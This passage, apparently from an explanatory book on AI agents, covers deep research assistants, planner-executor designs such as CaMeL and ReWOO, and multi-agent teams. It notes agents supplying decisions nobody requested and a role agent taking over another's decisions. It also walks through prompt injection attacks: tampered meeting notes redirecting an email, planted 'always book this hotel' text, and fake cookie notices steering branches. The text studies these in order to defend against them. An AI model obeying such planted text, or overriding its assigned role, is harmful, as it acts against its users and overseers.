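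The experiment used general models with web search instead of the commercial products, and it covered one pair of companies on one day. It shows that an agent can supply a decision nobody requested, but not how often ChatGPT or Gemini does so.

Facts about the user seem to affect the recommendation much more than the searches. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, gave agents research tasks along with some background about a user, then changed a single fact. In one task, a student wanted a backpacking route through Southeast Asia, and the two versions differed only in whether the student was male or female. Language-model judges read the agents' requests and reports without knowing which version had produced them, and recorded which of the two users each one suited. The score for a pair of reports is

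d = (s_P − s_Q) / 2

Here s_P and s_Q are the scores of the reports for users P and Q. A report scores +1 if its main advice suits only P, −1 if it suits only Q, and 0 if it suits both or neither. A pair scores 1 when each report suits only its own user, and 0 when the changed fact did not change the direction of the advice. The average pair score was 0.83 for final recommendations and 0.15 for search and reading requests, which the researchers scored in a similar way.

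The two averages are not strictly comparable. A request for hotel prices suits almost any traveller, so requests were likely to score lower. The judges also reached a usable reading for only 63 per cent of the report pairs. But in a related experiment, the agents investigated the same broad subquestion for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons, which suggests that they gathered similar material and tailored it when they wrote. A supervisor who watched only the searches would have had little idea what the agent would recommend.

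### Whether the citations support the text

A reader can check a report by following its citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated this check for public search and research assistants. They put 303 questions to nine systems, split each answer into statements and downloaded the listed sources. A language model then judged whether each source supported each statement.

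Let C_ij be 1 if statement i cites source j and 0 otherwise, and let F_ij be 1 if source j supports statement i and 0 otherwise. Two of the measures are then

citation accuracy = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ C_ij

citation thoroughness = Σ C_ij F_ij / Σ F_ij

Suppose a report has seven citations, four of them correct, and there are ten pairs in which a listed source supports a statement. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57 per cent, because three citations point to sources that don't support the statement. Its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40 per cent, because it leaves out six of the ten supporting pairs.

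The results for three of the deep research systems, in per cent, date from August 2025:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 79.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5 | 53.6 | 97.5 |
| One-sided answers to debate questions | 54.7 | 80.1 | 63.1 |

GPT-5 did best on all four measures, but its reports were by far the longest. A typical report made about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations, of which about 40 did not support the text. A reader who checked five citations at random would have a good chance of finding a bad one, but little chance of finding the one that mattered most to the conclusion.

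The exact rates are uncertain. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 on 100 checks). The researchers could not retrieve about 15 per cent of the web pages and excluded them. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in its table and 40.3 per cent in its text. Both companies have since updated their products, so the figures are better evidence of which errors can occur than of how often they occur now.

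### Documents that never reach the report

Citation accuracy and thoroughness are both calculated only from the sources that the report lists. Suppose four studies found that a drug works and six found that it doesn't. An agent finds the four favourable studies first, searches for more like them and stops. Its report describes all four correctly and wrongly concludes that the drug works, yet it scores 100 per cent on both measures.

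A reader can check a false statement against its cited source, but is unlikely to notice the six missing studies, because no sentence in the report leads to them. To find them, the reader would have to know the subject already or repeat the search that the agent was supposed to save them from doing.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this problem by giving agents a fixed collection of documents. Each document i has an evidence score Y_i between −1 (strongly against a claim) and +1 (strongly for it). If there are N documents, the collection as a whole supports the average

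θ* = (1/N) Σ Y_i

The researchers compared this with the average over the documents an agent read. In the drug example, with scores of +1 and −1, the whole collection averages −0.2 and the four studies the agent read average +1.

They then replaced the web search in Open Deep Research, a public agent, with a search of such collections. They ran the agent on each of 36 debatable questions, three times with the supporting documents ranked first and three times with the opposing documents first. After two documents, the average of what it had read differed from the collection's average by 0.57, and reversing the ranking moved it by 0.58. The early documents also affected the later searches. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search the two runs were using different queries in 64 per cent of pairs.

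These conditions were harsher than ordinary use. Real search engines don't usually put all the documents on one side of a question first, and two documents would be a poor sample in any order. The effect of ranking was also smaller on questions from medical reviews. But in commercial products too, what an agent reads early can influence what it looks for next, and so which documents it never sees.

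Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction that combines a predicted score for every document in the collection with the probability that the agent would select each document it opened. This cut the error after two documents from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone, without any reading by the agent, cut it to 0.24, so most of the improvement came from having the complete list of documents. Someone auditing an agent on a fixed collection has that list, unlike a reader whose agent searched the open web.

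*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), a smaller evaluation of the commercial products, also points to omissions. It tested how well OpenAI's and Google's assistants wrote surveys of language-processing research. Both were below average at finding the more valuable papers, and Google's reports often left out many of the sources the assistant had collected. The evaluation covered only a few reports, and both products have changed since.

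The debate questions in *DeepTRACE* show another kind of omission. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side. For example, they asked GPT-5's deep research why we should ban bottled water, and separately why we should not. Each report argued mainly for the side that the question implied. The report against a ban cited a university where the number of plastic bottles in the waste rose by 8.5 per cent after a ban, because students bought other drinks.

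A user may ask a leading question, such as why we should ban bottled water, without noticing that it asks for only one side. The assistant can fairly be said to have done as it was told, but the user may then mistake a long report with many citations for a balanced one. This user would learn more from reading the two reports together than from checking every citation in either.

### How often readers open the sources

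Small studies suggest that most readers rarely check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chat assistants and judge the accuracy of the answers, but the students rarely looked at the references. They looked most often with ChatGPT, where they hovered the mouse over about 22 per cent of references and clicked on about 12 per cent. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

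Those were short answers from 2025, and a reader may check a report on an expensive purchase more carefully. But professional researchers don't always check carefully either. In the survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly.

Neither study measured whether a wrong report changed anyone's decision, so neither has a figure comparable to the stall rates in the icing experiment. Unlike the command display in that experiment, a deep research report provides evidence along with its recommendation. This evidence can only protect readers who look at it, and the report doesn't show them any evidence the agent missed.

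### Research with a browser attached

OpenAI soon offered research and action together in ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025. It combined deep research with the abilities of Operator, an agent released that January that controlled a web browser by clicking and typing. In an update to *Introducing deep research* (2025) on the day of the launch, OpenAI said users could now get research that went "even deeper and broader", with a visual browser, by selecting agent mode from a menu. The original deep research mode stayed available.

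In agent mode, the couple's assistant could compare cars and then book a test drive through a dealer's website within one agent loop. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, so a boundary still existed, but it depended on the model recognising that an action was consequential. The original mode didn't rely on that recognition, because the agent had no tool for booking anything.

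OpenAI kept deep research alongside agent mode. In February 2026, it let users connect deep research to other apps, restrict its searches to trusted sites and interrupt it while it worked. The help page from November 2026 still describes deep research as a separate mode, which reads from connected apps but does not write to them. OpenAI therefore removed the boundary between analysis and action only for users who chose agent mode.

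OpenAI could lift this boundary by adding a browser and a menu entry, so the model's abilities did not create it. The remaining limit on write actions covers connected apps but not live websites, where a lookup can still have side effects, as in the Medicare case.

### A firm boundary before action and a loose one before decision

Deep research does better than ReAct on the assignment test, at least for the finished report. A second person independently labelled a sample of Sharma and Suchdev's reports and agreed with the first on 45 of 48 labels, which included which company, if any, a report ranked higher. Readers can evidently tell an explicit ranking from a description, but some sentences fall in between. One report credited Microsoft with "the more predictable five-year earnings architecture" and Alphabet with "the larger strategic upside". It ranked neither company higher but could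 easily steer a cautious investor towards Microsoft.

The steps before the report are harder to sort. Liu and colleagues treat gathering, drafting and finalising as kinds of activity that an agent can alternate between, not as fixed stages. In 84 of the 86 runs in which an agent both searched and saved a draft, it saved the first draft only after its last search. Drafting therefore followed acquisition in these runs, but analysis overlapped with acquisition, because the agent must have interpreted its earlier results to choose the later searches.

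On the setting test, action implementation gets the same result as it did with browsing agents, because a designer can withhold the tools that write or send. Decision selection can't be turned off this way, because the agent may still recommend an option when a user asks only for facts. A developer could add a program that deletes recommendations from the report, but the report would still reflect the agent's criteria and omissions.

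The inspection test gives its best result just before action. The couple can take a week over the report, show it to a mechanic and ignore it, whereas the pilots in the icing experiment had to respond before the aircraft stalled. The boundary between acquisition and analysis is weaker. The couple can watch the agent visit websites and interrupt it, but neither company's help page says that the agent pauses to show what it has gathered and waits for approval before writing.

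Some researchers want to make the finished report easier to check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each important claim should link to the specific evidence for it, that reports should show contradictions between sources, and that checking should take little effort. It also argues that an activity log is not enough. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples sentences from the components of three open-source research systems to find which component introduced a citation mistake. Both approaches start from what the system wrote, so they would catch the 40 bad citations in a long report more easily than the six missing studies.

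A pause after the searches would give the user a chance to notice a gap, since a list of sources is much shorter than a report. A car enthusiast might see at once that a popular model was missing. The couple probably wouldn't. They would do better to have a second agent search for reasons against the recommendation without seeing the first agent's sources. It might miss some of the same things, but it would not start from the same early finds.

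## CaMeL and other systems that plan before they read

A deep research assistant chooses its later searches after reading its early results, so a misleading first page can affect everything that follows. In a planner–executor system, one component writes a plan and another carries it out. In stricter versions, the planner finishes before the system reads anything from outside. These stricter versions plan, read and act in separate components, so they might seem to restore the four stages.

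### Plans that the agent can revise

*Learning When to Plan* (2025) contains a prompt for the loosest version. After every observation, the agent reviews its plan, writes a new one if the old one is out of date, and outputs exactly one action. The written plan makes the run easier to follow, but the same model writes both the plan and the action after reading each result, so this is ReAct's loop with a written plan added.

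FIDES, a system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides some results from its planner. The harness labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. If a result would raise the security label of the planner's context, the harness stores it in a variable instead. Otherwise the planner reads the result and can change its plan. Under FIDES, the shop agent could replan after reading the company's own order record, but its planner would not receive the text of the courier's page.

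ReWOO, whose name stands for "reasoning without observation", removes revision altogether. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, split the agent into three modules. A Planner writes the whole plan at once, with a placeholder for each result. Workers run the tools and fill in the placeholders. A Solver reads the plan and the evidence and writes the answer. For the Colorado question in the ReAct example, a plan of this kind might be:

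1. Search Wikipedia for "Colorado orogeny" and store the result as E1.
2. Ask a language model which area the eastern sector extends into, given E1, and store the answer as E2.
3. Search Wikipedia for E2 and store the result as E3.
4. Ask a language model for the elevation range, given E3, and store the answer as E4.

The Planner wrote both steps before either ran, although the search in step 3 depends on what the agent found in step 1. The ReAct agent narrowed its ambiguous "High Plains" search, but this plan has no step for that, so the Solver would have to work from a page about two different regions.

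### Whether planning ahead improves results

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to save money. A ReAct loop is expensive because the harness sends the whole history to the model again on every pass. Let Q, C and S be the lengths, in tokens, of the question, the instructions and the worked examples, and let H_j be the combined length of the thought, call and result at step j. Over k steps, the model reads

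k(Q + C + S) + Σ (k − j) H_j

tokens, where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. ReWOO needs only one model call for the plan and one for the answer, apart from any models that serve as tools. If its plans and evidence are about as long as ReAct's steps, it reads roughly

2Q + 2C + S + Σ H_j

tokens, with the sum running from 1 to k. Suppose a task takes five steps of 200 tokens, with a question of 100 tokens, instructions of 300 and examples of 1,100. ReAct then reads 9,500 tokens and ReWOO about 2,900.

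In tests with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, ReWOO used 64 per cent fewer tokens on average over six sets of questions. It was also slightly more accurate on all six. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column shows the same model answering directly without tools:

| Questions | ReAct | ReWOO | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 37.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59.4 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
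| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 26.8 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 64.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 64.1 | 66.0 | 52.8 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 58.6 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The paper describes the average gain as 4.4 points, but the gains in its table average 2.6. The larger figure looks like a relative improvement. The physics set had only 53 questions, so its gain amounts to one more correct answer. On general knowledge and sports, the model did best with no tools, so part of ReWOO's advantage over ReAct there may be that using tools hurt its performance less.

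Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs for each method to see why planning ahead helped. They found misleading or wandering reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. When one tool failed, ReAct often tried another and then went back to the first, until it reached its token limit. ReWOO never reached the limit, but more of its failures involved searches that returned nothing relevant (29, compared with 20 for ReAct). Some of its plans also relied on a wrong guess about what a search would return. For example, a plan might look up a person on Wikipedia and then try to extract the person's age from a page that didn't give it.

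In another test, every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero, while ReWOO still answered 13.2 per cent of the questions correctly. Xu and colleagues count this as robustness, but it is less reassuring for a supervisor, because the Solver had no evidence and must have relied on what the model learned in training, or guessed.

They also describe a task that is poorly suited to advance planning. An agent in a simulated room with drawers, shelves and cabinets has to put a vase in a safe, but it isn't told where the vases are. A planner that can't look has to list every place a vase might be, while an agent that observes as it goes can stop at the first vase it finds.

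These experiments are weak evidence that a separate plan improves success on questions whose steps are easy to foresee. They used a 2023 model that was easily distracted by long contexts, and newer models may gain less.

### A program for sending Bob a document

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the plan into a computer program for security against prompt injection rather than efficiency. It builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the system using the CaMeL paper's main example, in which a user asks, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

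A privileged model receives this request and nothing else. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_from_drive(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
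```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a step in the program requires reading outside text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value of a type the program specifies, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, and the privileged model never receives that value.

The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their origins. In this example the tags develop as follows:

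| Step | Who or what does it | Origin of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | Interpreter, through the notes tool | The notes file |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes file |
| Extract the address | Quarantined model | The notes file |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter, through the drive | The drive, using a name from the notes |
| Send the email | Interpreter, after a policy check | – |

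Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy. The policy is a short function that takes the call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". It might always allow the search for notes but allow an email only if the recipient is trusted.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. Adding an instruction to send the payroll file as well doesn't change the program, because the privileged model has already written it. But the attacker can instead replace Bob's address with another one. Willison's original design did not stop this, because the quarantined model would extract the false address and the system would send the document there. CaMeL tags the address as coming from the notes. If the address is not on the user's list of trusted addresses, the interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask the user first.

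The interpreter can't detect tampering in the notes, so the policy stops the email even if the notes are accurate and Bob has a new address. Users or their organisations therefore have to write policies and keep them up to date, a burden Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

### Control flow and data flow

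*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines control flow as which calls a program runs, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values through those calls. In Bob's case, the steps from finding the notes to sending the email are part of the control flow, and the document's name and the address are part of the data flow. CaMeL protects the control flow by fixing the program in advance, and its tags and policies limit what an attacker can do through the data flow.

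This division does not match the boundary between analysis and decision selection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a hotel-booking assistant that makes a fixed plan to query hotel providers, choose the best hotel by the user's criteria and book it. A quarantined model reads the hotels' descriptions and rates how suitable each hotel is. The program always makes one booking, so the control flow is the same whichever hotel is chosen. But the choice of hotel, which matters most to the user, depends on the ratings in the data flow. A hotel owner who writes "always book this hotel" in the description can't make the assistant send emails, but might win the booking.

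Under the four-stage model, choosing a hotel is decision selection. This design splits that stage between its two language models. The privileged model determines that the assistant will book a hotel, and the quarantined model's analysis largely determines which one.

Programs with conditions create a similar problem, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their version of CaMeL operates a computer through its screen, and its programs include steps for closing cookie notices. If an attacker puts a fake notice in an advertisement, the quarantined model may give the interpreter that notice's coordinates. The agent then follows its program exactly and clicks through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen, which makes it hard to write a policy for one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends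 CaMeL to several agents, accepts branch steering as a limit of the guarantee, under which untrusted data can't add a branch to the plan but can select any branch already in it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes the protection. If a system labels some data as untrusted, changing that data can't influence any value that still counts as trusted. The paper's CaMeL example shows that security also depends on the policy. An email address comes from untrusted text, but the policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, so the message passes the check with an untrusted recipient. In Bob's case, a policy like that would have allowed the document to go to the attacker.

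### A decision made before the evidence

Bob's program reverses the 2000 order by putting the main decision first. The privileged model decides to send an email before any part of the system has read the notes, so it would have written the same last line even if the notes recorded that Bob no longer wanted the document.

A plan with conditions weakens this objection. In the earlier tiger example, an agent can decide before hearing anything to listen twice, open the opposite door if it hears the tiger on the same side both times, and otherwise keep listening. It still chooses the door only after it has the evidence. Older automation usually worked this way too. Engineers wrote a rule for choosing a treatment or a warning, and the machine applied it to each new set of data. A CaMeL program with good conditions is closer to that kind of automation than a ReAct agent is, and it keeps the 2000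 model's order of stages in every case its planner covered.

The cases are hard to foresee because a web page can contain almost anything, whereas each act of listening has only two possible results. If each result could be any of b relevant kinds, a plan that covers n results in a row may need up to bⁿ paths. With three kinds, that is 27 paths for three results and 2,187 for seven.

Real plans can be much smaller because many paths lead to the same next step. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo, a common test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, averaged 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches. They also measured programs for operating a computer, written with a method that makes the planner prepare for many possible screens. These averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

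Even with this preparation, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models that look at the screen before each action. For smaller open models, planning ahead raised performance by up to 19 per cent. The planner's instructions also included ready-made routines for common problems, such as recovering from a failed click, so separating planning from execution may not account for all of these results. The measure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so when it allows more than one attempt, it overstates how often users would succeed if they could not tell which attempt was right.

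### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. A drop of seven percentage points is small for protection that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

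Other researchers have measured a larger loss in completed tasks than the original paper did. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the tasks without attacks. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with a competing system of their own, and an adapter or a weaker model could account for part of the loss. Attacks rarely succeeded in either comparison, as in the original paper, but the size of the loss in completed tasks remains uncertain.

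AgentDojo may also overstate how well systems with fixed plans perform. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result, so a system that never replans could in principle solve the other 94 per cent. For example, an agent asked to pay the bill in a named file can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it knows the amount.

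Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed a far smaller share of these tasks than of AgentDojo's. The new tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer more tools, so the fixed plan is probably not the only reason for the drop. Because every task requires replanning, the test is as one-sided as AgentDojo, but in the opposite direction. Neither benchmark measures how often ordinary users ask for something that an agent can't plan in advance.

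### What a fixed plan costs in different jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten kinds of application and find that how much an agent loses by planning before it reads varies a great deal. An email and calendar assistant loses little, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. If the user asks it to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, it can plan a loop that messages each person once, even though it hasn't yet compiled the list.

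A database assistant loses more, because it can still write a query and plot the result but can no longer look at the result and decide that the question needs another query. An assistant that sorts files may be unable to commit to a set of commands if the right command depends on what an earlier one finds. Even if it commits to only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them, an injected instruction could still get it to move private files to a public drive.

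The safest design they consider for a coding assistant gives the agent only a strictly formatted summary of outside code and documentation, with method names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent then can't read explanations or examples, which programmers often need. They conclude that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so developers should build agents for particular applications and combine several protections.

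### How replanning brings back the loop

For the shop agent's late order, a planner could write a program that reads the order record and the courier's page, has a quarantined model classify the parcel as lost, delayed or delivered, and takes a different action in each case. But if, according to the courier's page, customs is holding the parcel until the shop sends an invoice, none of the three branches would send it.

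The program can stop and prompt the manager, which is safe but leaves the manager to do the work. Or the harness can call the planner again, but a useful new plan requires information about the invoice. If the harness supplies the text of the page, the planner chooses its next steps after reading untrusted text, as a ReAct agent does, except that it writes a whole plan on each pass instead of a single tool call. An attacker who can write on the page can then influence which actions the new plan contains.

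The harness could give the planner only a label from a fixed list, such as "held by customs". An attacker could then choose between labels but could not write instructions. With eight labels, each reading of the page could give the planner only one of eight messages. The drawback is that someone must still foresee results such as a customs hold, though when writing the labels rather than the plan.

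Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that complex tasks make replanning necessary. They describe CaMeL as lacking a feedback loop from results to plan, and their clearest example of a task that needs one is debugging. A programmer looking for a fault can't know in advance which files and logs to read, because where to look next depends on what they have already found. Even a harmless error, such as a missing software package, can break a fixed plan.

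The position paper proposes letting plans change but restricting who approves the changes. A model could judge whether a new plan is malicious, provided it receives only narrow, structured information instead of raw text from outside. People would settle ambiguous cases, such as whether to install a package that a web page recommends. The paper makes a stronger case for replanning than for this safeguard. It includes no experiment, so it doesn't show that such a judge would resist a determined attacker.

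Several newer defences keep the loop and check the agent's actions. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent name the tools it might use next before it reads the next result. If it then calls a different tool, the system examines the call more closely but doesn't automatically block it. *Kairos* reports that its defence cut the attack success rate on *AgentDyn*'s tasks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent. Without attacks, the agent completed 51.7 per cent of the tasks with the defence and 53.3 per cent without it. During attacks, however, the defence lowered completion from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Keeping the loop therefore seems to preserve more ordinary usefulness, but this defence still let some attacks through.

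### The three tests applied to CaMeL

CaMeL does much better than ReAct on the assignment test. In Bob's program, an observer can label the calls that find the notes and fetch the document as acquisition, the two extractions as analysis, and the email as implementation. The program records the decision to take those steps. The assignment is still ambiguous when a value determines something that matters to the user, as when the quarantined model's rating determines which hotel is chosen. *PlanGuard* (2026), another defence that plans in isolation, has the same problem when a user asks an agent to pay a bill contained in an email. Its planner can confirm that the user wants to make a payment, but not the recipient or the amount.

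CaMeL also makes the levels of automation easier to set. A designer could replace the call that extracts Bob's address with a box where the user types it. That would lower the automation of one piece of analysis without changing the other lines. A policy that requires approval for every email would also lower the level of implementation. Decision selection is less independent, because the program specifies both what the agent will do for the user and what it will read. A user who wrote the whole program would take over both choices, as the manager would in the shop agent's loop.

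The design passes the inspection test between the decision and the first act of reading, a point that earlier agents lacked. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds an automatic check there. It converts the program into a diagram of all the program's possible states, and a standard verification tool tests whether any path through them breaks a rule, such as never isolating a computer from the network without the incident response team's approval. If one does, CaMeLoT sends that path to the planner and requests a repaired program before any tool runs. The check sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

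A person could review the program at the same point, but would be approving a decision before the analysis exists. Bob's program shows that the agent will send one document to one address, but not yet which document or address. In their advice on risky decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues assume that people have the analysis when they decide. To give the supervisor that information, the system would need to pause again just before sending the email, when the document and address are known.

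At that pause, CaMeL can show a supervisor where the address came from, which ReAct's written reasoning can't reliably do. The tags record that the address came from the meeting notes whether or not a model mentions it, so a supervisor who doubts the address knows which file to open. The tags don't show whether the quarantined model read the file correctly.

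## Teams of agents with separate roles

A developer can also divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions, context and agent loop. If the agents are called "researcher", "analyst" and "executor", their titles resemble the stages, and each has to pass its result to the next in a message that the harness can record or hold. CaMeL separates its components by limiting what each may read, but a job title sets no such limit, so an observer has to look at what each agent does.

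### A lead agent, its subagents and a citation step

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of its assistant, Claude. One test question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. For a question like this, a lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, which is limited to 200,000 tokens. It then creates several subagents to search in parallel. The lead agent waits for them to finish, combines their findings, and either creates more subagents or ends the search. A separate CitationAgent then links the claims in the report to passages in the documents.

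| Part | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | The user's question, later the findings | Plans, divides the work, combines the findings, decides when to stop | Task descriptions, later the report |
| Subagent | An objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, limits on what to cover | Plans, searches, judges the results, refines its queries | Its findings |
| CitationAgent | The report and the documents | Finds the passage that supports each claim | The report with citations |

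A subagent would be the "researcher" of this team, but its work covers all four stages. It might open a company's website (acquisition), notice that the list of directors is two years old (analysis), choose to look for a newer filing (decision), and save the names it finds to a file (implementation). The lead agent has divided the work by subject, giving each subagent different companies, and each subagent works as a ReAct agent with a smaller question.

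The CitationAgent is the closest to a single-stage role, since matching sentences to documents is analysis. But it starts from a finished report, so like the citation checks on deep research products, it can't detect a document that the subagents never found. Anthropic writes that this step ensures proper attribution, but gives no error rate.

### Gains from roles or from a bigger budget

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent, though the company did not publish the underlying scores. Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per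 cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens, so the 90.2 per cent is poor evidence that dividing the roles helps.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on a matched budget, using the same tools and prompts. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed the others and checked their work. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange. The table gives the single agent's success rate in per cent, then the relative change for the best and worst team:

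| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 (centralised) | +57 (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9.2 (decentralised) | −35 (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9 | +5.6 (decentralised) | −11 (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | +1.7 (independent) | −19.2 (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −2.1 (hybrid) | −14.9 (independent) |
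| Planning in a simulated game | 56.8 | −39.1 (hybrid) | −70.0 (independent) |

Across all teams and tasks, the average change was −0.3 per cent. On web research, the closest match to Anthropic's use, the best team gained 9.2 per cent. The two tests differ in other ways, but this suggests much of Anthropic's gain came from the larger budget.

Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule fits software repair and the game, but on office work a decentralised team still improved slightly on a baseline of 62.9. The paper also reports the hybrid team's result on office work inconsistently, as 1.2 per cent below the single agent in one passage and as a success rate of 21 per cent in another. For software repair and command-line work, each combination of model and team was tested on only 20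 tasks, so small differences there mean little. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may coordinate better.

### A team divided by stage

The game tasks are the most relevant here, because the centralised team divided some of them almost exactly by stage. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Kim and colleagues judged the first two agents redundant, since the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up a budget that the single agent could use for the task. Centralised teams did 50.3 per cent worse than single agents on the game tasks.

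In the financial tasks, where teams did best, the orchestrator divided the work by subject, as Anthropic's lead agent does. One agent read news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third studied effects on operations. The large gains in both studies are therefore evidence for splitting a question into parallel parts, not for giving each stage its own agent.

Programmers have also tried to separate decision from implementation. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes coding tools from 2024 in which a large model explained a change in words and a small model rewrote the file. Cognition, the company Yan writes for, used this method in its coding agent Devin. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the explanation and made the wrong edit. By 2025, according to Yan, a single model more often chose and made the edit in one action.

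These two failures don't show that dividing work by stage must fail. The game tasks were so short that there was little to divide, and the small editing models were weak. A long legal investigation might benefit from a separate analyst, but Kim and colleagues' examples don't test that.

### Roles by prompt and roles by permission

ChatDev, a research system that simulates a software company, assigns roles through prompts. The same language model can act as chief executive, chief product officer or programmer, depending on the description the harness puts in its context. Cemri, Pan and colleagues found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that the product officer sometimes took over the chief executive's role, defining the product and making the final decisions alone. The prompt made this less likely, but nothing in the program prevented it.

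They also built a team for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday services such as email, music and contacts. Agents in this team have different access depending on their role. Each has the documentation for one service, and a supervisor agent, which is also a program, holds the user's login details. The music agent can't log in to the email account unless the supervisor gives it the password, even if it tries to take on another role.

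Limited access did not make the hand-offs reliable. In one run, the supervisor agent gave the phone agent an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the login required a phone number, but it didn't pass this on. The supervisor agent didn't ask, and the task failed.

Permissions also restrict what an agent can do more effectively than what it can write. A "researcher" with only a search tool can't place an order, but it can still write "The parcel is lost, so send a replacement." If the executor follows that advice, the researcher has made the decision. The developer could require the researcher to fill in a form with fields for the last scan and its date, but no field for advice. This would keep the recommendation from reaching the executor, though the facts would still reflect the researcher's choices, as in a deep research report.

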